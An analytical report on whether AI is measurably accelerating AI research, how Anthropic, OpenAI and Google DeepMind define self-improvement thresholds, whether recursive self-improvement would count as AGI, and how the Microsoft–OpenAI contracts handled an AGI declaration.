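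Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two alternative tests. Anthropic's models would pass the first if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times what those employees cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

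The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. "Critical" is closer to full automation. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework distinguishes between speeding up progress and replacing research teams. The table compares the most demanding tests.

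| | Speed of progress | What AI could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier rate | All its research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A research scientist, at a superhuman standard |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates | Any team at Google working to improve AI, at similar cost |

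In each row, passing either test is enough to reach a threshold. Progress at METR's estimated pace would roughly meet Anthropic's speed test and fall far short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind gives no number, so a twofold acceleration might or might not count. When OpenAI announced its research intern in September, it did not claim to have reached either of its levels.

Anthropic is the company closest to declaring that a threshold has been reached. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold for automating entry-level research, but added that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed it. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no separate threshold for entry-level research.

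In a risk report published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

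METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was warning investors in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration test. Ajeya Cotra argues from METR's study in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the redacted evidence.

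Better calculations alone would not settle whether the threshold has been met, because words such as "plausible" and "substantially" leave Anthropic room to decide. The test does not mention AGI, and the policy attaches no commercial rights to the threshold. Anthropic's plans for this level include logging all critical AI development work and publishing risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

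### How much faster are the researchers?

Anthropic clarified in its policy in April that doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective compute" grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase.

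If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to make up the rest, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips contribute equally, so that research output grows with the square root of each, tripling that output without extra chips takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra applies this reasoning to a range of assumptions and estimates a speed-up of four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because researchers have also used up more of the easy discoveries after several months of faster progress. At that speed, each researcher works as if ten days passed for every day outside. Cotra thinks Anthropic could not have matched this by hiring any number of people.

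Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, compared with the fourfold gain that its engineers reported in April. The agreement with Cotra's calculation is striking, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found its staff survey of little use for judging the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, which are now long out of date, yet believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

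Cotra's calculation also bears on the argument about chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour alone could never double research output. Yet if METR's central estimate is right and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, algorithms in the policy's example must be improving about 2.6 times as fast as before. Either chips hold research back less than that elasticity implies, or the acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate, or AI caused less of it. METR's range is wide enough that any of these could be true.

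### What companies say in public

In June 2025, well before OpenAI published any of these measurements, Sam Altman described AI's help with AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He conceded in the same sentence that this was different from a system rewriting its own code with full autonomy. His description is so loose that it would cover almost any useful coding assistant.

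OpenAI was more careful in its September post, describing its figures as progress towards recursive self-improvement and admitting that nobody at the company yet knew how to reach the full version safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. His warning makes the announcement harder to dismiss as mere promotion, although saying that one's technology is dangerously powerful can also impress investors.

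The forecasts are getting closer. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is slightly later. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year, but whether it will compound is an open question.

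### What would show that the loop sustains itself?

Task success measures an ability at one moment. If OpenAI's agents went from 46% to 90% because people found a better training method and bought more chips, the rise would not show whether AI's own contribution was growing. The amount of code has the same weakness, as would even an accurate productivity survey.

Even a doubled pace of research is not enough to show recursive self-improvement. If AI doubled a laboratory's pace once and then got no better at research, the laboratory would gradually slow down as its problems got harder, unless new staff and chips made up the difference.

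Cotra has a good reply to part of this. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips was just enough to maintain the old pace. If staff and chips still grow at the old rates, a laboratory can sustain a doubled pace only if AI's help keeps increasing, so a full year at that pace would be evidence of feedback. But if the pace only holds steady while staff and chips keep growing, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, and progress would slow if that growth stopped.

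A direct test requires measuring the two opposing effects in Burtsev's model. The first is how much faster research goes with each new AI model than with the previous one, given the same people and chips. The second is how much more work the next improvement of the same size will take.

A laboratory could estimate the first number by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others, keeping each team's share of chips fixed. It would then compare how much the teams improved training efficiency, rather than how much code they wrote. For the second, it could track how much work each successive gain takes with the same staff and model. It would have to repeat both measurements over several generations of models, since one good model could be luck.

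Neither OpenAI's two posts nor the public part of METR's study contains both numbers. METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

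## Would recursive self-improvement count as AGI?

A laboratory that made both measurements and found that its loop sustained itself would still not have shown that it had AGI. Most definitions of AGI compare a system with people across a wide range of mental work, while recursive self-improvement concerns only AI research and its effect on later research. Under the best-known definitions, a developer could have AGI without recursive self-improvement, or recursive self-improvement without AGI.

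### Sufficient, necessary, both or neither

Recursive self-improvement is sufficient for AGI if every system that has it is AGI, and necessary if nothing can be AGI without it. Whether it is sufficient or necessary depends partly on how strictly one defines the term. This section starts with a strict definition, in which AI does all AI research without human help and the gains compound, because if that is not sufficient for AGI, no looser version is.

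If AGI meant being able to acquire abilities rather than already having them, recursive self-improvement would be sufficient for AGI but not necessary. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar definition from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who in 2015 described AGI as AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". A self-improving system that could train itself in any skill it lacked would arguably qualify. So would a system that learned new jobs the way people do, even if it had never improved an AI model.

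*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) treats self-improvement as necessary but not sufficient for AGI. It ranks systems from level 0 to level 4, with "Baby AGI" at level 3 and full AGI at level 4. To reach level 2, "Self-Improving AI", a system has to keep improving its capability relative to the resources it uses for at least seven days in a row, in at least one domain. A system that spent a week getting steadily better at writing chip routines could still be two levels short of AGI.

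*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar scale, on which self-improvement is both necessary and sufficient for AGI. A system reaches the AGI level if it shows sustained, autonomous self-improvement across diverse sets of tests. Self-improvement is sufficient only because it must be this broad, so a system that improved only at AI research would not qualify.

Two imaginary systems show why many people would say that neither recursive self-improvement nor AGI implies the other. The first, which I. J. Good did not consider, is a specialist that works entirely in text and code. It designs, runs and evaluates AI experiments better than any human team, and each version builds a better researcher, but it miscounts the mugs in a photograph of a kitchen. The second is a generalist that can do the mental work of a capable adult in any field, including AI research. Each gain in its research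 leads to a smaller one, so its improvement never becomes self-sustaining.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, producing markedly more advanced systems. The paper lists Recursive AI separately from AGI and notes that such types of AI can arrive before or after AGI. Burtsev's model also keeps the two separate, since the modeller has to choose where on the capability scale to put AGI.

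Whether AGI requires self-improvement depends on how loosely the term is defined. If it covers any help AI gives to AI research, AGI would almost certainly involve some self-improvement, because a system that matches people at most mental work can do some of that research. Current models already help in this way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with more computing power, new approaches to AI and large collectives of agents, so on its account AI could go well beyond AGI by another route.

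### How uneven are current models?

The example of a specialist that cannot count mugs exaggerates a real pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

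The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the models' average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. Some of that fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on visual perception than on text.

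Kelly and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so they built the test from questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The figures therefore do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, and a random sample of everyday questions would probably have produced higher scores.

Other tests of vision have mixed results. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short questions on skills such as reading text and tracking objects, found that models were consistently weak on tasks people do easily. But in *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat people at judging where things are in real scenes. It scored 94% to their 87% on questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and 86% to their 71% on questions that involve a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another. The comparison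 is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. On simulated scenes, people did better than all the untuned models. Current models can certainly see, but they are good at some visual tasks and unreliable at others, and it is hard to predict which.

Unreliability may matter less in AI research than in most other work, because one success in several tries is often enough. Given several attempts, the five best models in Humanity's First Exam could solve every group of questions. A research agent can often make several attempts, for example by writing four versions of a training routine, testing each automatically and keeping the fastest one that works. A pharmacist, by contrast, has to fill every prescription correctly. AI could therefore come to run much of AI research before it is dependable enough for many ordinary jobs. The argument is weaker for the most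 expensive parts of research, because a laboratory cannot train its largest model four times and keep the best.

### "Is AGI" and "will shortly produce AGI"

The best argument for treating self-improvement as the threshold is that every ability an AI system lacks is a problem in AI research. A system that misreads photographs needs better training data, a new architecture or a separate vision model, and finding such fixes is AI researchers' job. If AI can do that job as well as they can, it can fix its own weaknesses. If the gains also compound, it can fix them quickly, and errors such as miscounting mugs would be temporary.

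Past progress on vision in OpenAI's models gives a sense of how fast improvement could be. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, zero out of ten for visual processing and GPT-5, released in August 2025, four. Human researchers took 29 months to make that progress. At ten times the pace, it would take about three months if research was what limited it. Some of the progress probably came from more chips, which faster research does not supply.

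Even if every step of this argument is right, it shows only that the system will soon produce AGI, not that the system is already AGI, just as a student who is certain to qualify as a surgeon next year still cannot operate today.

A defender of the threshold can reply that people also have to learn skills such as keeping accounts or reading an X-ray, and we don't call an adult less than generally intelligent for needing a training course. This is a good reply when the learning is quick. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend evaluating an AI system as a whole, including any built-in tools and modules. If the specialist responded to a photograph by training a small vision model in ten minutes and then counted the mugs correctly, we could fairly credit it with that ability. If it needed six months and a new large model, the ability would belong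 to its successor. Large training runs still take months, so the second description fits better for now.

Morris and colleagues say that a definition of AGI should focus on a system's potential, not its deployment. They mean that a system should count once it has demonstrated the required tasks, even if nobody has put it to use, perhaps for legal reasons. They do not give credit for tasks that a later system will be able to do, so the potential to build such a system does not help the current one qualify either.

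The forecast is also less certain than it looks. The loop could die out before the system gains the missing abilities, as in one of Burtsev's simulations. Some abilities may depend on things that research cannot produce, such as recordings of the physical world or more chips. Others, such as comforting a grieving customer, are hard to score automatically, so a system would struggle to tell whether its changes were improvements. The developer also has to aim the research at the gaps. A system assigned to make training cheaper might get extremely good at that without learning to interpret images. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), existing self-improving systems show promise in coding and some other domains, but it is unclear how well such loops can make frontier AI research more efficient.

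If the specialist lacked five abilities and had an independent 90% chance of acquiring each within a year, it would have only a 59% chance of acquiring all five. If the same obstacles affected all five, that chance would be closer to 90%. Either probability would be a strong reason for a developer to tighten its security and warn the government, but it would not show that AGI already exists, because the specialist would still lack the five abilities.

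### What the main definitions would make of it

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder reports both definitions in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His co-founder Demis Hassabis defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities. The table applies these and three other definitions to the specialist.

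| Definition | What a system has to do | Would the specialist pass? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No. AI research is a small part of that work. |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Only if its skills reach well beyond research. Poor vision alone need not rule it out. |
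| AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Score 100% across ten cognitive abilities | No. Any serious weakness keeps it below 100%. |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | No. Most people can count mugs, and few can do AI research. |
| AGI (Hassabis) | Show the full range of human cognitive abilities | No, although it might pass his physics test. |

The Charter's test is harder than it may appear. Morris and colleagues think it best matches "Exceptional AGI", two levels above "Competent". They suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. Even if physical work is excluded, a system that specializes in AI research fails the test. It could earn its owner billions by inventing cheaper ways to train models and still be unable to do most people's jobs. Those earnings wouldn't make it AGI,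 and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions in value too. A generalist system that only equals people also fails, because the Charter's definition requires it to outperform them.

The levels proposed by Morris and colleagues are the most favourable of the five to the specialist. They rate a system separately on performance and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the performance levels as the 50th percentile of skilled adults for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert", the 99th for the level now called "Exceptional", and better than everyone for "Superhuman". A system that excelled only at AI research would be narrow AI, like the Go program AlphaGo. But AI research draws on writing, programming, planning and statistics, so a real research system might well reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. It could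 then count as a Competent AGI even if it were bad at interpreting pictures, because the standard requires competence only on "most" tasks.

If a self-improving system qualified as AGI, it would be because of its abilities alone. The first principle Morris and colleagues set out is that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. They mention recursive self-improvement only as something people speculate an AGI might be capable of. They do require an ability to learn new tasks, but a system can do that without speeding up AI research.

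A later Google DeepMind paper, which Legg also worked on, makes it much harder to overlook a system's weak areas. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues divided cognition into ten faculties, among them perception, memory, attention and social cognition, and proposed comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. In their view, a system that scores below the sample's median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. They do not set a pass mark for AGI.

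Hendrycks and colleagues go furthest in this direction. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people to measure ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Those scores are over a year old, and newer models would presumably do better. A specialist AI with full marks on seven abilities and GPT-5's marks for vision, hearing and speed would score 83%, which is short of the 100% their definition requires for AGI.

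They also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread an enormous transcript instead. This works well enough in a laboratory, where an agent can keep its results in files, so success at AI research is poor evidence of the underlying abilities. Averaging scores can hide a weakness further. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 1% on the tenth has an ordinary average of 90%, a geometric mean of 63% and a harmonic mean of 9%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates models' scores with a range of such formulas, which penalize low scores more and more heavily, so that severe weaknesses show up.

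The generalist can pass this test whether or not its research gains compound, and without acting on its own initiative. In a comparison of AGI definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this one omits autonomous agency, which a system would need to run AI research without people.

Legg's minimal AGI is further still from self-improvement. Few people could design a training run, so a system could be a minimal AGI and have no talent for AI research. In the interview that The Decoder covered, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. He could be right about 2028 even if no laboratory has a self-sustaining loop by then. Full AGI is closer to self-improvement, because its ability to develop new theories would presumably extend to theories of machine learning. Even then, limits on chips and the growing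 difficulty of research could stop the gains from compounding.

In May 2026, Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 a possibility, Axios reported in *DeepMind CEO: AI agents are a "practice run" for AGI* (2026). He has since shortened his forecast to two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

His proposed test is to train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily, in *DeepMind CEO: "AGI Must Surpass Human Intelligence"*, quotes him as saying that if it could, "that would be AGI". But the test measures depth in one science, while his definition requires breadth. A system that derived the field equations but miscounted the mugs would pass the test and fail the definition. The test would also require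 a new model, trained from scratch on old texts, so a pass would be better evidence about the developer's training methods than about the model it was selling at the time. If an AI specialized in AI research passed, that would be impressive evidence of originality outside its own field, but the rest of human cognition would remain untested.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models of the time were already AGI. They said generality matters most, and those models could discuss almost any subject, work in many languages, handle images as well as text and learn new tasks from a few examples. If they were right, recursive self-improvement could not be the threshold for AGI, because strict recursive self-improvement had still not happened three years later.

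Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is essential but objected that a system also has to perform well. A model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is general without being competent. They classed the models of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", roughly as capable as an unskilled person.

That objection is now much weaker. Genewein and colleagues cite AI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, long a central assumption of computer science. This work is too advanced to be called "emerging" mathematics. The remaining objection is that AI is unreliable and has weak spots between its strengths, and results from Humanity's First Exam can support either side. Someone who thinks AGI has arrived can point to the 98% score on a single try and argue that few tired people would do better. A sceptic can reply that a competent adult who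 can solve a famous problem would not also misread a neon sign.

Legg told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that it was too early to declare that AGI had been achieved, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. That month, Legg, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika launched the institute with an essay that defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They wrote that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but that they expected those gaps to close soon, so Legg's disagreement with those who say AGI has arrived is over a few years.

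Agüera y Arcas has since helped develop a different idea. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. A company whose model specialises in AI research could then more easily claim AGI. It could combine that model with a good vision model, a speech model and a few dozen others, and ask for the whole collection to be judged. This seems reasonable if the models work together without people having to fix problems between them. But then the collection would qualify as AGI, and it would still qualify if its AI research model were mediocre.

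### The case for dropping the term

Some researchers would rather drop AGI as a goal because so many incompatible definitions are in use. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues for this and collects conflicting definitions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines AGI as flexible and general intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Another definition in the paper requires AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. A system could meet Marcus's definition and still fall far short of the other, so two people who both predict "AGI by 2029" may expect very different systems by then.

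AGI may also not be a single event. Genewein and colleagues suspect that a series of changes across science and technology is more likely than one transformative step when human-level AI appears. If so, using a single word for the moment of arrival encourages people to watch for one step rather than for the series of changes.

Besides Recursive AI, Hendrycks and colleagues define other terms more specific than AGI. "Cyberwarfare AI" can run sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and "Replacement AI" does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Each would call for a different response, and each could be reached before the others. If AI had taken over a developer's research, the developer could say so directly, and outsiders would know what evidence to ask for.

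Those who want to keep the term AGI think measurement would make it less vague. Burnell and colleagues complain that the lack of a clear framework fuels subjective claims, and they propose tests rather than a new vocabulary. Abandoning the term would also be difficult because the public now uses it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, writes that the public takes AGI to mean computers as intelligent as people and able to do most or all knowledge work. If a company declared AGI because its models had begun to improve themselves, the statement might be true under the company's own definition, but most people who heard it would understand it in the sense Ng describes.

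## What did an AGI declaration do under the Microsoft–OpenAI contracts from 2019 to 2025?

Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2019, OpenAI's board could withhold the company's most advanced technology from Microsoft by deciding that it was AGI. In 2023, the companies reportedly added a second test based on profit. By October 2025, OpenAI would have needed an expert panel to confirm its declaration. If the panel had done so, Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models, but OpenAI's revenue-share payments would have stopped.

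The 2019 agreement became public as a trial exhibit, but outsiders know about the 2023 terms mostly from press reports and about the October 2025 terms mostly from the companies' own summary.

### The 2019 agreement

The 36-page agreement became public during *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued OpenAI and Microsoft and accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

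The contract's wording is almost the same as the Charter's, but the Charter refers to "systems" and the contract to a single system. A company with one model for law, another for accounting and a third for software could argue that the three together met the Charter's definition. Under the contract, it would also have had to argue that they formed one system.

The definition is so loose that a lot depends on who applies it. OpenAI wrote in a public description of its structure that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). This was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the business, and Microsoft had no seat on it. The description did not include an outside judge or a right for Microsoft to object.

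In his first complaint, filed in 2024 and excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Musk alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore fell outside the exclusive licence that Microsoft had obtained in September 2020. His claim had some support from Microsoft's own researchers, who had called GPT-4 an early, though incomplete, version of AGI. But Musk also acknowledged in the complaint that OpenAI's board decided what counted as AGI for the purposes of the licence. Because the board had not declared GPT-4 to be AGI, Microsoft kept its rights to the model whether or not Musk was right.

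OpenAI also said that an AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", which applied only to pre-AGI technology. Read literally, this excludes the AGI system but leaves the licences for earlier technology in place, so Microsoft could have kept selling products built on GPT-4 even after OpenAI declared a later model to be AGI.

Willison describes a broader effect, writing that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void". OpenAI's own wording is better evidence and supports the narrower reading, but it doesn't settle every case. Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI and a year later released a small model that was clearly not AGI. Microsoft's licence would have covered that model if "pre-AGI" refers to ability, but not if it refers to time. The local news site Piedmont Exedra, reporting on the trial testimony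 of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, writes that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI. That fits the reading based on time slightly better, though a reporter's paraphrase is weak evidence on such a fine point.

It is also unclear what "other commercial terms" included. In its July 2019 announcement, OpenAI said Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. If that arrangement was one of these terms, OpenAI could have run an AGI system on a Microsoft competitor's computers.

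### Why both companies accepted the clause

OpenAI needed capital, but its nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefited everyone. The clause let OpenAI sell rights to its current technology without selling rights to AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises a 2025 report by The Information, says the clause was originally meant to keep one profit-driven company from having sole possession of a potentially world-changing technology. OpenAI also introduced a limit on investors' returns in 2019, which had a similar purpose.

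Emails and depositions that GeekWire found among more than 200 court documents suggest that Microsoft's leaders saw AGI as remote. Musk's lawyers selected these documents to support his case, so they give a partial picture. In early 2018 Harry Shum, then head of Microsoft's AI research, recalled visiting OpenAI a year earlier and finding no sign of an immediate breakthrough. According to The Decoder, "everyone laughed at" the clause at first. If Microsoft thought AGI was decades away, it would have expected to give up very little by accepting the clause.

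Microsoft wanted help with a more immediate problem. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Nadella and Scott preferred to invest in OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was the most promising approach. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion, and received a commercial licence and the exclusive cloud contract.

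The finance chief, Amy Hood, expected most of the money to come from selling computing power. She said that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure's revenue would far exceed the capped return on the investment. She was also unimpressed by the cap, which she said was "larger than 90% of public companies".

Microsoft also effectively had a veto over some of OpenAI's decisions. An OpenAI memo from June 2019 gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, mergers and dissolution. Approval required a majority weighted by how much each investor had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total. The decisions GeekWire lists do not include a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI, so Microsoft apparently could not block the declaration that would end its claim on OpenAI's best technology. Six years later, its veto over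 changes to the company's structure gave it a way to renegotiate the AGI clause.

### The profit test of 2023

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, bringing its total to $13 billion. According to The Decoder's summary of a 2025 report by The Information, the deal added a definition of "Sufficient AGI" to the AGI clause. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. Microsoft had to approve the method for working this out.

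The maximum came from OpenAI's cap on returns. Microsoft's maximum was $92 billion at the time of the deal, about seven times its investment, and it later rose. An earlier report by The Information, from December 2024, put the combined maximum for OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, at about $100 billion. That report, which Willison quotes, was based on documents OpenAI had given investors. Neither company has published the 2023 agreement, so both figures depend on The Information's reporting.

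The system only had to be capable of earning the money, so Microsoft could have lost its exclusive rights before it received any of the $92 billion. The test still gave Microsoft some protection, because OpenAI could not have met it with a brilliant system that had no commercial use.

Because Microsoft had to approve the method for calculating profit, it could have delayed a finding of sufficient AGI for years by insisting on a short period and a long list of costs, without disputing what the system could do. Suppose the board had a system that would bring in $40 billion a year and cost $25 billion a year to run, for an annual profit of $15 billion. The total would be $75 billion over five years, which falls short of the required $100 billion, but $105 billion over seven years, which is enough. If the method also counted $5 billion a year in research costs, the seven-year total would drop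 to $70 billion, which is again too little. The public reports don't mention a time limit or any rules about costs.

The two reports differ on whether the profit test replaced the original definition. According to the December 2024 report, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems able to generate the required profits. According to the 2025 report, the companies added the profit test to the existing clause, and the board could still cut off Microsoft's access by finding that OpenAI had reached AGI in the ordinary sense. The later account is more detailed and better explains why Microsoft fought so hard in 2025 to remove the clause. Microsoft would have had less reason to do so if it could have held up any declaration by rejecting the accounting.

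The contract also barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder, which relays the Journal's report, doesn't link the bar to the 2023 deal, so it may be older. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which indirectly confirmed that some restriction had existed.

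### Why Microsoft wanted the clause gone

OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI, and the clause looked more dangerous once Microsoft had seen how the board worked. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media. Altman said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

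A year later, four directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, whose executives heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before he did. The board could presumably have declared AGI with as little warning.

Microsoft gained some informal influence over who would make the decision, though it still had no seat or vote on the board that could end its rights. While Altman was negotiating his return, he discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Nadella turned down one candidate, and Scott gave another a "strong strong no".

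By then Microsoft also depended more on OpenAI's technology. According to Piedmont Exedra's account of the trial, Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's know-how and could place 20 of its own employees there full-time. But Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft had hired to lead its own AI work, struggled to reproduce OpenAI's models and reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not sharing what the contract required. In the worst case for Microsoft, a declaration would have cut it off from OpenAI's AGI while the contract still barred it from building its own. The public reports don't show whether a declaration would have lifted that restriction.

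In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could eventually sell shares to the public. It needed Microsoft's approval, which Microsoft withheld. According to The Decoder's summary, Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its rights to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030, while OpenAI wanted to reduce Microsoft's 20% share of its revenue. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with artificial superintelligence, a higher threshold.

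The two chief executives also disagreed about how close AGI was. Altman suggested it was close. Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and proposed a different test, in which the world economy would have to grow by 10% a year, enough to double in about seven years. A system could easily meet the 2019 contract's definition well before it had that effect, since companies take time to adopt new technology.

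### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a preliminary memorandum on September 11, 2025, and announced the final terms on October 28. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel now had to verify the declaration. As OpenAI described the process, only OpenAI could start it. OpenAI could have built a system that met the definition and kept every term of the contract in force by not declaring AGI.

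The most important change for Microsoft was that a declaration would no longer deny it the AGI system itself, as it would have under the 2019 terms. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so it could have gone on selling the system for years after a declaration.

A verified declaration would still have cost Microsoft a good deal:

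- Its rights to research IP, the confidential methods behind the models, would have ended on verification. Otherwise they lasted through 2030.
- OpenAI's revenue-share payments would have ended too. The announcement gave no other end date for them.
- Its licence would have stopped being exclusive, and so would Azure's position as the cloud through which other businesses reached OpenAI's models. OpenAI wrote that both would last "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", without specifying whether that meant the declaration or the panel's verdict.

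Microsoft was also free to pursue AGI, alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would face limits on computing power. OpenAI said these limits were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they would not have affected Microsoft immediately.

According to the announcement, the limits on computing power applied until OpenAI declared AGI, while Microsoft kept its rights to the research methods until the panel verified the declaration. If the contract follows the same wording, Microsoft could have used OpenAI's methods to build AGI without those limits between declaration and verification. The lawyers may well have closed this gap in the full agreement, which the companies have not published.

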